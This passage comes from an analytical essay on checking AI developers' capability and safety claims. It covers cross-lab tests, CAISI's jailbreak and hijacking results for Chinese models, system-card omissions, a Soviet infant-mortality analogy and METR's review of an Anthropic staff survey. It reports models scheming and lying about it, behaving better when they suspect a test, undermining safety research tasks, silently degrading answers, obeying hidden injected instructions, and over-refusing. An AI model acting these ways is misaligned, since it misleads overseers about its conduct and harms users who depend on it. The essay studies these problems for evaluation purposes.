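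Not all the data came from the labs, because Epoch had its own results for at least three of the nine publicised benchmarks, including FrontierMath. For those, the test could detect whether a company had trained its model for the benchmark, but not whether it had reported a score from a flattering set-up, since Epoch's own measurements replace figures like OpenAI's 25% for o3.

The gap could also have an innocent cause, since companies may work harder on skills that customers pay for. The publicised group leaned towards programming and mathematics, while the other included creative writing and computer games. The test is some evidence that the average benchmark score in 2025 was not wildly inflated, but it provides little evidence about any particular company or launch.

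### Models that outsiders cannot run

An outsider can run a released model to establish its score on a given date with known settings, and check whether that score matches the developer's claim. If the score is lower, the outsider can try more computing power or better tools, but even the best result is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

None of this works for a model like the o3 preview. Epoch's 10% score is for the preview's successor. The best independent evidence about the preview is ARC Prize's test on non-public questions, which ARC Prize could run only because OpenAI gave it access to the model. Epoch also tested GPT-5.4 before release with OpenAI's permission. Companies decide which unreleased models outsiders may test, and when. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the capabilities index, but outsiders can't repeat the measurements behind its scores for unreleased models.

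Mathematics offers a partial way round this. On 1 September 2026 Epoch announced FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 problems that mathematicians had not yet solved, so there were no known solutions to leak. The problems are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. If a company publishes a proof from an unreleased model, outsiders can verify it without access to the model. They still have to take the company's word for how much computing the proof took, how much people helped, and how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve.

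## Safety tests repeated by outsiders

Epoch AI could grade o3 on FrontierMath without OpenAI's help because every problem has a definite answer. Safety tests have no such answer key. The tester has to write requests that a model should refuse, decide which of the company's safeguards to leave on, and judge whether each reply is harmful. Two testers who choose differently can get very different failure rates from the same model, even if neither makes a mistake.

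### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, the connection that customers' software uses, and compared them with four of its own models. Two of these, o3 and o4-mini, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly. To avoid interrupting the tests, each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models.

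Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly on a test in which they had to keep a password secret while a user tried to extract it. In another test, a user pressed the models to break their operator's instructions, and the Claude models did slightly better than o3. But OpenAI's testers had found those conversations by probing OpenAI's own models, and then replayed them to Claude. Conversations that exploit one model's weaknesses may not work as well on another model, so this second test probably favoured Claude.

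OpenAI also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It altered each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. An automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read many of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which tended to mark tactful refusals as compliance.

The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions, so they made few false statements. The OpenAI models answered far more often, and got more questions right and more wrong. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. The first gives false answers to 15% of the questions and the second to 50%, although each is wrong half the time when it answers. In one of OpenAI's two tests, o3 and the Claude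 models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

The last group of tests measured scheming, in which a model breaks a rule and then lies about it. OpenAI ran each of 13 simulated jobs 100 times per model and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least.

Anthropic relied more on long automated conversations. According to an unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, one automated investigator ran 50 investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. Anthropic found o3 better behaved than its own Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the Claude models to help simulated users with misuse. On extreme edge cases, o3 wrongly refused about 4% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic warned that its test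 software didn't run OpenAI's models the way OpenAI recommends, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage.

The exercise supported the broad pattern in OpenAI's earlier publications. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak than its reasoning models, and it took Anthropic's results as outside confirmation that o3 was robust. But neither company tried to reproduce a particular published rate. OpenAI ran its own tests on Claude instead of repeating Anthropic's, and cautioned that the results don't show how often the models misbehave in real use.

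### The US government's tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can test most Chinese models without the developer's cooperation, because it can download them and run them on its own servers. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, to answer 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

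CAISI also tested for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads while doing a job for someone else. On average, agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading US models. The rates varied with the attack. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to steal login codes in 37% of tests and the US models in 4%. *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* (Daily Security Review) reports that in another set of tests, DeepSeek V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading US model in none. NIST's announcement doesn't give the number of requests behind its percentages or compare them with any safety figures from DeepSeek.

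CAISI made that kind of comparison for capability in May 2026, when it reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The gap came largely from benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's report. For example, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60% on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science test GPQA Diamond, so the gap doesn't mean that DeepSeek invented its scores. CAISI had also fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop any that made V4 Pro look good. However, its report includes no safety results, so readers can't learn from it whether V4 Pro resists jailbreaks better than R1-0528 did.

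CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, again included safety results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of 10 tasks that asked it to build working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models but less often than other Chinese ones. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. Z.ai had reported no results for safeguards or hijacking, so these figures could not be compared with the lab's own. CAISI did reproduce two of Z.ai's capability scores.

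Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute joined CAISI to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) states that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The report gives neither a refusal rate nor a safety figure from Moonshot, so this second measurement also can't show whether a developer's own safety claims were accurate.

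### Why safety rates are hard to reproduce

The two July reports give GLM-5.2 scores of 21% and 24% on the same test of building software attacks. Published jailbreak results for DeepSeek vary much more. Fortune (2025) reported that in early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek R1 and all 50 worked, while OpenAI's o1-preview failed 26% of the time. CAISI measured a 94% failure rate for the updated R1-0528. Holistic AI found that a different DeepSeek version failed against only 13% of attacks, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. DeepSeek may have improved its models, but the testers also used different prompts, and nobody can separate the two effects using the published figures.

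Graders are another source of disagreement, and their mistakes matter most when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is *p*, and a grader catches every real failure but also marks a fraction *f* of safe replies as failures, the measured rate is *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*. When *p* is 1% and *f* is 3%, the measured rate is about 4%, and about three-quarters of the measured failures are grading errors. A researcher can estimate *f* by reading a sample of replies and then correct for it, roughly as OpenAI did with Claude.

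Graders that make no errors may still measure different things. In the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI counted how many requests the model fully complied with, and separately measured how much relevant detail its replies contained, which jailbreaks often reduced. A model that agrees to a harmful request but gives a useless answer would look safer on the second measure than on the first.

CAISI keeps its malicious hacking requests and biology questions private. Publishing them could help attackers, and developers could train their models to refuse those particular questions. But secrecy prevents developers and other testers from repeating the measurement, and readers from judging whether the requests were as clearly harmful as CAISI says.

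A model's safeguards may also include filters and instructions outside the model. In its 2026 safety tests, CAISI tested US models with their companies' filters switched on, but tested Chinese models without any added filters. Someone who downloaded the Chinese models would get them without those filters too, and could also remove their trained refusals. The comparison therefore fairly shows what attackers can obtain, but it is a poor guide to the safety of Z.ai's own chat service, which CAISI didn't test.

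Relaxed filters in the OpenAI–Anthropic exercise may have made both companies' products look less safe than they were. In one test, the models had to act as a mathematics tutor without giving away answers. OpenAI left out the developer message, a layer of instructions that its customers can use, because Claude had no equivalent. With that message included, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose to more than 0.75.

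### Models that notice the test

OpenAI found passages in the written reasoning of both Opus 4 and o3 in which the model concluded that it was probably being tested. Recognising a test has little effect on a mathematics score, because it doesn't help the model solve the problems. But a model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would with a real user.

Let *a* be the fraction of test runs in which the model suspects a test, *r*₁ its failure rate in those runs, and *r*₀ its failure rate when it suspects nothing. The measured rate is

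*a* × *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *r*₀.

If a model suspects a test 80% of the time, always behaves well when it does, and fails 5% of the time when it doesn't, the tester will measure a failure rate of 1%. With real users, if it never suspects a test, the rate will be 5%. A larger sample will only make the 1% estimate more precise. The tester has to make the scenarios more realistic or find out how suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

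OpenAI said that such awareness could have affected its results but didn't estimate by how much. In June 2026 the company Neo Research found that several Chinese models could also detect safety tests, as reported in The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. It also found that a three-year-old jailbreak still worked on V4 Pro, though not on Qwen3.6-Max or Kimi K2.6, so a model that can detect safety tests can evidently still fail them.

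### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester sends a model *n* harmful requests and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p* and the requests are independent, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit is approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

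After 300 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Ticong reports that DeepSeek V3.1 handled 97.5 million requests, or about 3.5 million a day, in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. The table shows how many failures a day would be compatible with a clean test if the upper limit on the failure rate applied to all of those requests.

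| Clean trials | Upper limit on failure rate | Possible failures in 3.5 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 350,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 35,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,500 |
| 10.5 million | 0.00003% | 1 |

A failure rate measured on harmful requests applies only to harmful requests, and most real requests are harmless. If a model gets 3.5 million requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, it gets 3,500 harmful requests a day. A test of 300 harmful requests with no failures suggests that the model would fail on at most about 1% of these, or 35 a day. To estimate daily failures, an analyst therefore needs to know how common harmful requests are, which usually only the company knows.

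The rule also limits what the published tests can show. If a model never schemed in 100 runs of one of OpenAI's simulated jobs, its true rate of scheming on that job could still be as high as 3%. If each of Anthropic's 50 investigations of a model was equally likely to uncover some bad behaviour, and none did, the true rate could still be as high as 6% of investigations.

Small samples are much better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. All 50 of the Cisco team's prompts worked on R1, which puts R1's failure rate on prompts of that kind above 94%, with 95% confidence. GLM-5.2 accepted ten times out of ten, which puts its acceptance rate on similar tasks above 74%, with the same confidence.

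Adding near-copies of the same question doesn't help much. OpenAI's 60 questions in about 20 versions make roughly 1,200 trials, and if a model passed them all, the rule would give a limit of 0.25%. But if the model responds the same way to every version of a question, the 1,200 trials contain no more information than 60, and the limit is 5%. The true limit is between the two and depends on how similarly the model responds to different versions.

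### Attackers don't choose at random

The rule of three assumes that the tester's requests are a random sample of those the model will receive. An attacker breaks this assumption by trying different approaches until one works and then reusing it. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported that this later Moonshot model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% under one type of attack on its safeguards.

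A tester who sent Kimi K3.1 Pro 300 direct requests would have a 41% chance of seeing no failures. The tester could then correctly report that the failure rate for direct requests was probably below 1%. But that limit would understate the failure rate under attack by a factor of about 100, and even 3 million direct requests would not reveal the problem.

Random sampling measures the average failure rate across all phrasings of a request, but an attacker needs only the phrasing with the highest rate. If one phrasing in 1,000 always works and the others never do, the average is 0.1%, and 300 random attempts have a 74% chance of missing the one that works. Once somebody finds and shares that phrasing, everyone who uses it succeeds every time.

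CAISI deals with this by choosing the strongest attack it has for each model. In the GLM-5.2 hijacking tests, it tried the 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios, picked the best attack for each task and each route into the agent's data, and measured the success of those attacks on a separate set. Using fresh scenarios removes the luck that comes from picking the best of several results, as new votes do on Chatbot Arena.

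Attackers can also design an attack for a particular model. In earlier tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted hijacking better than most models, CAISI found that tailored attacks sharply raised the failure rate. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with an automated system that kept proposing new attacks, and recorded how the attacks' success rate changed with more attempts. GLM-5.2 took more attempts to hijack than other open-weight models but fewer than closed-weight US models. Tracking success over repeated attempts is more useful than a single failure rate because it indicates how much work an attacker has to do. But CAISI tested only one malicious task this way, with five runs, and a more skilled attacker might need fewer attempts.

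### The testers' own interests

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, yet OpenAI reported that Claude was better at following its operator's instructions, and Anthropic reported that o3 was better behaved than Opus 4. These findings deserve extra weight, like the Soviet refugees' approval of state health care. But each company knew the other was about to publish results on its models, which may have encouraged both to be polite. OpenAI also pointed out several times that GPT-5, released after the tests, had improved on the weaknesses Anthropic found.

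Rival labs also need each other's permission to test their models. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its models shortly after the tests in a dispute over terms of use, although both companies said this was unrelated to the tests.

CAISI has a political mandate. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and when it released the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". The choice of comparison models affects that conclusion. Hansen (2025) noted that CAISI left out Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that had produced misinformation and hateful language. Including Grok might have made the US average look worse. Policymakers may also act on the results. In August 2026 an article in Just Security proposed safety standards for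 AI models and argued that, on the evidence so far, no Chinese model would come close to meeting them.

CAISI's measurements don't all favour American companies. It found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. CAISI's political mandate probably influences which models it tests and which results officials emphasise more than it influences the measurements. An analyst can reasonably use CAISI's 94% for R1-0528 while doubting that its 8% for the American models it tested represents American models in general.

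China also has a government-backed tester, the research academy CAICT. In July 2025 it published safety results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), rating nine of them medium risk. But CAICT anonymises most of its results, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains, so outsiders mostly can't check whether the American and Chinese governments' testers agree about the same model.

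## What system cards leave out

Outsiders can check a company's published safety result by repeating the test, but if the company published no result, they have to decide how to interpret the omission. Western demographers faced this problem in the mid-1970s, when the Soviet Union stopped publishing its infant mortality rate (deaths before age one per 1,000 live births).

### The missing infant death rates

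The official Soviet infant mortality rate fell from 40.6 in 1959 to 22.9 in 1971, then rose to 27.9 in 1974, after which the state stopped publishing it. In 1980 Christopher Davis and Murray Feshbach, specialists in Soviet health care and population, used scattered local and regional figures to calculate rates of 29.4 for 1975 and 31.1 for 1976. If they were right, infant mortality rose by more than a third from 1971 to 1976.

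Soviet statisticians also left out very premature babies who died within a week. Davis and Feshbach added about 14% to allow for this, which brought the 1976 infant mortality rate to 35.6. They found that changes in mothers' ages and family size explained little of the rise. They blamed social and medical causes, including mothers' drinking and smoking, poor care during pregnancy and flu epidemics.

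The demographers Barbara Anderson and Brian Silver replied in *Infant Mortality in the Soviet Union* (1986) that the evidence for a real increase in infant mortality was weak, because better registration could have raised the reported rate. When a newborn dies, the family may register neither the birth nor the death. Suppose 1,000 babies are born in a district and 45 die, but 15 of those 45 are never registered. The reported rate is 30 deaths in 985 births, or 30.5 per 1,000. If better record-keeping cuts the number of unregistered babies to 5, the rate rises to 40 in 995, or 40.2 per 1,000, although no more babies have died.

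The geography of the rise supports this explanation. A writer using the pseudonym Maksudov, whose article the CIA assessed in *Notes on "Some Causes of Rising Mortality in the USSR"* (1982), worked out the average rate for Central Asia, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Azerbaijan. Those republics published almost nothing, but Maksudov could subtract the other republics' deaths from the national total. In 1974 Russia had 45% of births and a rate of 23, and the western republics had 26% of births and a rate of 18. The eastern rate was therefore

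(27.9 − 0.45 × 23 − 0.26 × 18) ÷ 0.29 ≈ 44.

The eastern rate calculated this way stayed near 34 from 1965 to 1972, then reached 53 by 1976. That jump accounts for about four-fifths of the national rise. Maksudov found such a sudden change medically implausible. He estimated that the real national increase was only 10 to 15% if the eastern republics had failed to record about 30% of infant deaths in the early 1970s.

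The Soviet Union published its infant mortality rate again in October 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986), the rate was 24.7 in 1970, 27.3 in 1980 and 26 in 1985. A Soviet medical article, *Infant mortality in the USSR* (1989), reported that the rate had risen 37.1% by 1976. Measured from the 1971 low, that rise gives a 1976 rate of 31.4, almost exactly what Davis and Feshbach had calculated.

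They had recovered the number that the state was hiding, but nobody has settled how many more babies died. The Soviet article attributed the rise partly to changes in recording. *Trends and differentials in infant mortality in the Soviet Union* (Velkoff, 1992) used the newly published data and concluded that better reporting explained most of the rise. *Issues of Data Quality in Assessing Mortality Trends and Levels* (Anderson and Silver, 1997) added that some local officials had falsified their figures. Anderson and Silver also suspected that officials recorded some infant deaths as deaths in the thirteenth month, which kept them out of the infant total. An analyst who recovers an AI company's unpublished test score would have the same difficulty, because the test itself may be a poor measure.

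### Three model reports and a checklist

Everyone could see that the Soviet rate had disappeared because the state used to publish it. A system card has no fixed contents, so readers need a list of what it could have included to notice what is missing. STREAM provides such a list for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the number of questions, the grading method and the scores of human experts.

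Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, applied a set of criteria to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each test, they marked every applicable criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Usually two of them scored a test separately, and then all three settled any differences. They then sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

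No report came close to meeting all the criteria. OpenAI at least partially satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Between them, the companies at least partially satisfied 16 of 23 criteria, so they could have improved a good deal by copying one another.

None of the three met the other seven criteria. No company printed a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion about the danger.

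Some omissions changed what the results appeared to show. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. The test's developer, SecureBio, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, but hadn't explained that the easier one might not distinguish the two models.

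Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts took the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors Gemini. Readers worried about weapons would still want to know that the model performed at about expert level.

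Outsiders could fill this gap because other researchers had published the human scores. They couldn't do the same for Anthropic's private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample question, readers can't tell whether a high score means the model recalls facts or can plan the steps of making a weapon.

The three companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for spring 2025, and had the impression that reporting had improved over time. In newer areas, companies are still deciding what to report. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) scored Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on what they disclose about whether people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Two of the researchers assigned the scores by judgment,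 so small differences between the companies mean little. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first from any developer to report how much reading the reasoning helps.

### The charge against Anthropic's card

A checklist shows whether an item is present, but a company can include a bad result and still draw attention away from it. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), at the Norwegian research institute Simula, accused Anthropic of doing this in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISS compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but didn't test the models.

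According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the card overstates how far outsiders can verify its results. Several of the strongest scores depended on Anthropic's internal test software, very large computing budgets or settings that its customers can't use. This criticism is well founded, because Anthropic never released Mythos 5 to the public and, by the time CAISS published its analysis, had switched off both models for everyone because of a US export-control order.

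CAISS also argued that Anthropic understated how far safety had worsened. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test its behaviour. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were also worse at blocking malicious instructions hidden in other text, and the model handled conversations about self-harm less well. Anthropic reported all this in the card, but CAISS thought it gave the findings little prominence under a reassuring headline.

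The evidence for this second charge is mixed. In the card's opening summary, Anthropic wrote that the models "perform similarly to our previous models" on harmful requests and user wellbeing. Two sentences later it acknowledged "some regressions" on suicide and self-harm, so someone who read only the summary would have learned about the problem. It added that new instructions in its chat service had largely dealt with the regressions.

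The sevenfold increase is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's launch announcement, which described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". Both statements can be true, because an average over many behaviours can change little when one of them changes a lot. If a model shows each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour in 1% of tests, and one of them rises to 7%, the average rises only from 1% to 1.3%. CAISS's summary also gives the ratio without the underlying rates, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would be much less alarming than one from 10% to 70%.

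CAISS found two problems that seemed specific to Anthropic. The company had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions. It had also added a safeguard, probably the one for requests about building advanced language models, that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without telling the user. According to the changelog in an online copy of Anthropic's card, the company later changed that safeguard so that an Opus model answers instead.

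Even so, CAISS judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google did about contamination and about how its models compared with competitors'. It found similar safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and called the problem industry-wide. CAISS could criticise the sevenfold increase only because Anthropic had published it. If readers punish companies only for the bad results they publish, companies will learn to omit them.

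### Should readers assume the worst?

In separate papers published in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained how sceptical readers could remove the benefit of withholding information. Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company can either publish its true score or say nothing. If readers assume that a silent company scored 50, the average, every company above 50 gains by publishing. The remaining companies average 25, so those between 25 and 50 then gain by publishing too. This continues until only a company that scored 0 has nothing to gain. Readers should therefore assume that a silent company has the lowest possible score.

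The argument requires that every company has a score, that publishing it costs nothing and that readers can trust any score a company publishes. Readers must also notice when a score is missing, which checklists like STREAM help them do. They must also agree on whether a higher score is better, and customers and regulators may disagree about that for hacking scores.

Publishing can have drawbacks for a company. If they are equivalent to losing *c* points, companies that score below 2*c* stay silent, and their average score is *c*. When *c* is 10, every company below 20 stays silent, and readers should assume a silent company scored 10 instead of 0. When *c* reaches 50, no company publishes.

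Testing is expensive too, so a silent company may have no result to hide. Let *p* be the probability that a company ran the test, and suppose that readers can't tell whether it did. A company with a bad result can then pass for one that never tested. Companies hide any score below

100 × *s* ÷ (1 + *s*), where *s* = √(1 − *p*),

and this is also the average score of all silent companies. If half of companies run the test, the value is 41. It falls to 24 if 90% do and to 9 if 99% do. Silence from a large developer on a standard test is therefore much worse news than silence from a small one on an unusual test. But if readers always excuse companies that haven't tested, a company that expects a bad result has a reason not to look.

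Danger and trade secrets can justify some omissions but not others. A detailed question about a pathogen could help an attacker whether the model does well or badly on it, so leaving it out is little evidence about the score. A percentage score would help an attacker much less. Elicitation methods can be commercially valuable, and companies give similar reasons for redactions in their risk reports. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies blank out the sensitive parts of a sample question, and let an independent party see the full elicitation details and confirm publicly that the elicitation followed good practice. A company that refuses even this has a weaker case for withholding the information.

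Communist governments behaved partly as Grossman and Milgrom would predict. Maksudov noted that Bulgaria updated its life expectancy in a joint statistical yearbook only when the figure improved, and that Mongolia kept repeating the 65 years it had reached in 1964–65. The Soviet Union also went silent after bad news, but it kept its infant mortality rate secret for nine years after the rate began to fall again in 1977. The state may have had little to boast about, since the rate was still above its 1971 low and more than twice the American one.

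Readers who assumed that Soviet health was still declining went too far. Nick Eberstadt, who reviewed Davis and Feshbach's study in The New York Review of Books in 1981, wrote that the decline "shows no signs of stopping" and cited an estimate by Feshbach that infant mortality could be as high as 40. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Union notes rise in its infant mortality* (1981) reported that Alexander Smirnov, a Soviet planning official, had acknowledged that June a rise of at least 13% over two decades, though he attributed it to better statistics. Eberstadt used this figure to calculate a rate of 42 to 45 in a later exchange of letters in the Review.

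The rate later published for 1980 was 27.3. Anderson and Silver's correction for the narrow Soviet definition adds 22 to 25%, raising that to only 33 or 34. The published rates also fell between 1960 and 1980, so Smirnov or the newspaper may have had the wrong starting year. Eberstadt had good reason to be suspicious, but he couldn't get a reliable number from one official's remark.

### Putting limits on what is missing

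An analyst can avoid choosing between trust and the worst case by calculating bounds. Suppose a company runs ten equally weighted safety tests and publishes six, with an average pass rate of 95%. If the missing four average *x*, the overall rate is

(6 × 95 + 4 × *x*) ÷ 10 = 57 + 0.4*x*.

Since *x* must be between 0 and 100, the overall rate is between 57% and 97%. The width of this range always equals the share of tests that are missing, which here is 40%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded Fable 5 handing about 8% of the tasks in its index to Opus 4.8. If the tasks count equally, that leaves a range of about 8 points for Fable 5's own score, compared with 44 points on the Vals AI science test.

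Further assumptions narrow the range, and each row of the table adds a different one to the original example.

| Assumption | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57–97% |
| The company published its six best results | 57–95% |
| An outsider runs one missing test and gets 70% | 64–94% |
| The company never releases a model that scores below 50% on any test | 77–97% |
| The previous model averaged 80% on the missing tests, and the new one is no worse | 89–97% |
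| The missing results are as good as the published ones on average | 95% |

A reader who takes 95% as the overall rate is making the last assumption, usually without noticing. It gives the most precise answer but is the hardest to defend, because the company chose which results to publish. Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges, but fewer people have reason to believe them. Charles Manski, the economist who developed this way of reasoning about missing data, calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility. The outsider's retest is the most useful entry in the table because it replaces an assumption with a measurement.

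Sometimes a company publishes a total that lets readers calculate what it left out, as the Soviet national rate did for the eastern republics. If the company in the example also announces an overall pass rate of 90%, the four missing tests must average (900 − 570) ÷ 4, or 82.5%. That still doesn't reveal the individual scores. Three could be at 100% and the fourth at 30%, and if the fourth covers biological weapons, its score matters more than the average.

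Bounds also help when a company reports how often something happened but not what effect it had. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 showed signs of treating the situation as a test, and acting on that belief, in 43% of its automated behavioural audits, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

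Suppose the model misbehaves in 2% of the audits. All those failures could have come from the 57% of audits in which it didn't suspect a test, and it might also have misbehaved in all of the other 43% if it hadn't suspected one. Without further assumptions, the failure rate of an unsuspecting model could therefore be as high as 45%. If both groups of audits were equally likely to make an unsuspecting model misbehave, the rate could be at most 2% ÷ 0.57, or 3.5%. This maximum also depends on Anthropic's tools having caught every case of suspicion. If the model had actually suspected a test in 80% of the audits, the maximum would be 10%. Anthropic could narrow the range by rerunning the same audits while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested.

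## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and the records behind them

Without a company's own records, an outsider can often only set bounds. METR, the evaluator that got Sonnet 3.6 to score more than twice what Anthropic had published, has read some of Anthropic's unpublished records. In 2026 it used them to check the conclusions of two Anthropic risk reports about the danger of AI models automating research. METR agreed both times that the risk was low, but objected to the evidence in the first report and the wording of the second.

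In both reports, Anthropic focused on models that automate AI research. It understands that field best and treats it as an early sign of what models could do in other fields.

### A survey of sixteen staff

In February 2026 Anthropic said there was a "very low" risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its usual tests of autonomous work were no longer conclusive because the models already scored near the top of most of them, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

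METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven people chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five chose something else. Anthropic messaged those five directly, and later explained that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic wrote in the risk report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

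One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but the answer is still missing, and METR objected to Anthropic counting it as a no. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

Even if all sixteen people had clearly answered "unlikely", that would have been weak evidence, because someone who thinks the chance is 1% has to tick the same box as someone who thinks it is 49%. After the follow-ups, the average of the sixteen estimates could have been anything from 0 to 53%. If the other boxes all stood for 50% or more, the average before the follow-ups was between 16% and 66%. Neither range supports a rating of "very low". METR recommended adding a box for chances below 1%, or letting people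 write in any percentage.

The sample of sixteen was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and they had all ticked "unlikely" without prompting, up to 17% of its staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. METR considered this a minor problem compared with the wide range covered by the lowest box, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. Suppose 20 of 100 employees think the model meets the threshold and 80 don't, and a tenth of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The first count is 26, made up of 18 correct answers and 8 mistaken ones. Following up with those 26 corrects the 8 mistakes, but nobody contacts the 2 people who wrongly answered "unlikely", so the final count is 18 instead of 20. This is closer to the truth than 26, but the remaining errors all make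 the model look less capable.

Employees may also find it harder to defend a worrying answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw no sign that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five employees, though it read only summaries of the exchanges.

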